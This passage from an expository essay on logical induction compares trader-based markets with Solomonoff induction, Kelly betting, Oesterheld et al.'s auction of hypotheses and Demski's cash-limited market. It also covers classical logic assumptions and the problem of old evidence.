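The main difference is that each of Solomonoff's hypotheses must predict the whole sequence, whereas a trader can specialise in a single pattern. For instance, the earlier trader that compares the prices of φ and "not not φ" needs no opinion on whether φ is true, so it has no q to put into the Kelly formula. Garrabrant and colleagues think this is one reason their method works, because each trader contributes a small piece of logical knowledge and the prices can come to respect many patterns, even though no single trader knows them all.

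Such a trader must see the current prices, which depend on its orders. Ordinary expert methods assume that experts give their advice before the learner predicts. *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice* (Vovk, 2007) had already shown that defensive forecasting can handle "second-guessing" experts, whose advice depends continuously on the learner's own prediction. For ordinary experts, it also matches the performance guarantee of the Aggregating Algorithm, a leading method for combining their advice. In both theories, continuity allows traders or experts to respond to a price or prediction that depends on them.

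### Later theories with explicit wealth

In *Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant (2022) groups the Kelly rule with other techniques that tend to maximise an expected logarithm, including Nash bargaining (a method for dividing gains between parties) and "arguably" Bayesian updating. Maximising the expected logarithm is the same as maximising the geometric average, in which possible amounts are multiplied instead of added. For the first bettor in the example, the Kelly bet raises this average from 60 cents to about 66 cents. Staking everything would raise the ordinary average to 80 cents but reduce the geometric average to zero.

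The link to Bayesian updating is easiest to see if we describe the Kelly bet another way. A bettor can divide all her money in proportion to her beliefs, spending a fraction q on shares of the sentence and 1 − q on shares of its negation. One share of each is together worth $1, so matched pairs are equivalent to cash, and the result is the same as the Kelly order. When the sentence is settled, she loses the money she spent on the side that turned out false.

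*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives each hypothesis a wealth account, but uses the accounts to make decisions. In each round, an agent chooses from several options. Every hypothesis recommends one, promises a reward between 0 and 1, and bids in an auction. Its bid is the promised reward or its wealth, whichever is lower. The agent follows the recommendation of the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward.

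Suppose the agent can take 60 cents or bet on a distant binary digit of pi, which pays $1 if the digit is 1 and nothing otherwise. If nobody can predict the digit, a hypothesis that recommends betting on it and promises $1 will lose about 50 cents on average each time it wins with a full $1 bid, so it soon can't afford such bids. A hypothesis that recommends taking the 60 cents and promises exactly that breaks even.

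Each hypothesis also receives an allowance. In one schedule, hypothesis i gets 1/(n × i²) dollars in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so it can always return to the auction, whereas Budgeter's shut-off is permanent. Yet the average allowance per round approaches zero. Since no account falls below zero, the winners can't pay more in bids than they receive in rewards and allowances. The agent uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward, so its total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance, which is about $24 over a million rounds under this schedule.

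This is closer to a market with real wealth than the 2016 algorithm, but it isn't Kelly betting, because a hypothesis may bet all its wealth. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether their criterion can be changed to yield coherent probabilities, as logical induction does.

In late 2025 Abram Demski sketched a market like the one in logical induction, but in which traders have limited cash. The n-th trader arrives on day n with 1/2^(n+1) dollars, so the total stays below $1. A trader can't spend more than it has, and it must hold $1 as collateral for each share it sells but doesn't own. The market values holdings at current prices rather than by their worth in plausible worlds, so a trader can gain or lose wealth before anyone has proved anything.

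For instance, suppose one trader wants to put 70 cents into a good and another wants to bet 30 cents against it. At a price of 70 cents, the first buys one share. The second sells one, and the 70 cents it receives plus its own 30 cents make up the $1 it needs as collateral. Kelly bettors with beliefs of 1 and 0 would place the same orders, and the price is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. Other traders in this market can follow different strategies, so the match with Kelly betting doesn't hold in general.

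### Does the market assume classical logic?

Demski proposed the new design because the old one assumes classical logic. Given that assumption, the fact that the limiting prices in logical induction obey the laws of probability may not be evidence that a good reasoner should follow those laws and the classical logic behind them. The 2016 market values every trade in worlds that already respect "and", "or" and "not". A sentence and its negation together are worth $1 in each of these worlds, so a trader can profit when their prices don't add up to $1. An earlier draft of the theory built in the same assumption through a trading rule that let anyone exchange a share of a sentence and a share of its negation for $1.

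Sam Eisenstat has worked out an unpublished version of logical induction that uses intuitionistic logic, in which "A or not A" isn't automatically true. In this version, the prices of a sentence and its negation need not add up to $1. Conditioning on "A or not A" recovers the classical probabilities.

The objection is sound, but it doesn't undermine the theorems, which specify the worlds they use. Traders also still have to discover all the patterns that go beyond "and", "or" and "not". However, the market can't serve as an independent argument for classical logic. The traditional Dutch book argument has the same limitation, since it assumes that exactly one of the tickets on a sentence and its negation will pay.

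### Credit for old evidence

Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory when Einstein's general relativity explained the discrepancy. They counted this as strong support for Einstein. An ideal Bayesian couldn't do so, because she would have considered every possible theory from the start and taken the orbit into account as soon as she learned of it. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour raised in 1980.

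Logical induction lets new ideas enter late, since trader k joins on day k. But that trader starts with a fixed stake and earns nothing for patterns it would have spotted earlier. Garrabrant and colleagues claim only a weak solution, in which the market gets better over time at finding patterns in data it already has. The market finds new theories by going through all the programs on a list, which doesn't explain how a scientist comes up with a good theory.

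One proposed remedy is to subsidise new traders according to how they would have done had they traded earlier. The Kelly market shows what the right subsidy would be in a simple case. Suppose a new bettor believes that an event has an 80% chance of happening in each round. It happened in eight of the last ten rounds, and the price was always 50 cents. She would have multiplied her money by 1.6 in each of those eight rounds and by 0.4 in each of the other two, or by about 6.9 in all. If she would have started with 1 cent when the other bettors had a dollar in total, she should now enter with 6.9 cents. Wealth is then divided as if she had bet in all ten rounds.

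The danger is that someone can design a bettor after seeing the results. A bettor with the ten outcomes written into her program would have doubled her money every time and would claim a 1,024-fold gain. Starting wealth can offset this if it halves with each extra bit of program length. Ten outcomes take about ten bits to store, so she would start with 1,024 times less money and gain nothing from memorising the results. The 2016 algorithm doesn't guarantee such a penalty, because its weights depend on a trader's place in an arbitrary list. Retroactive subsidies would need a list that puts simpler traders first.
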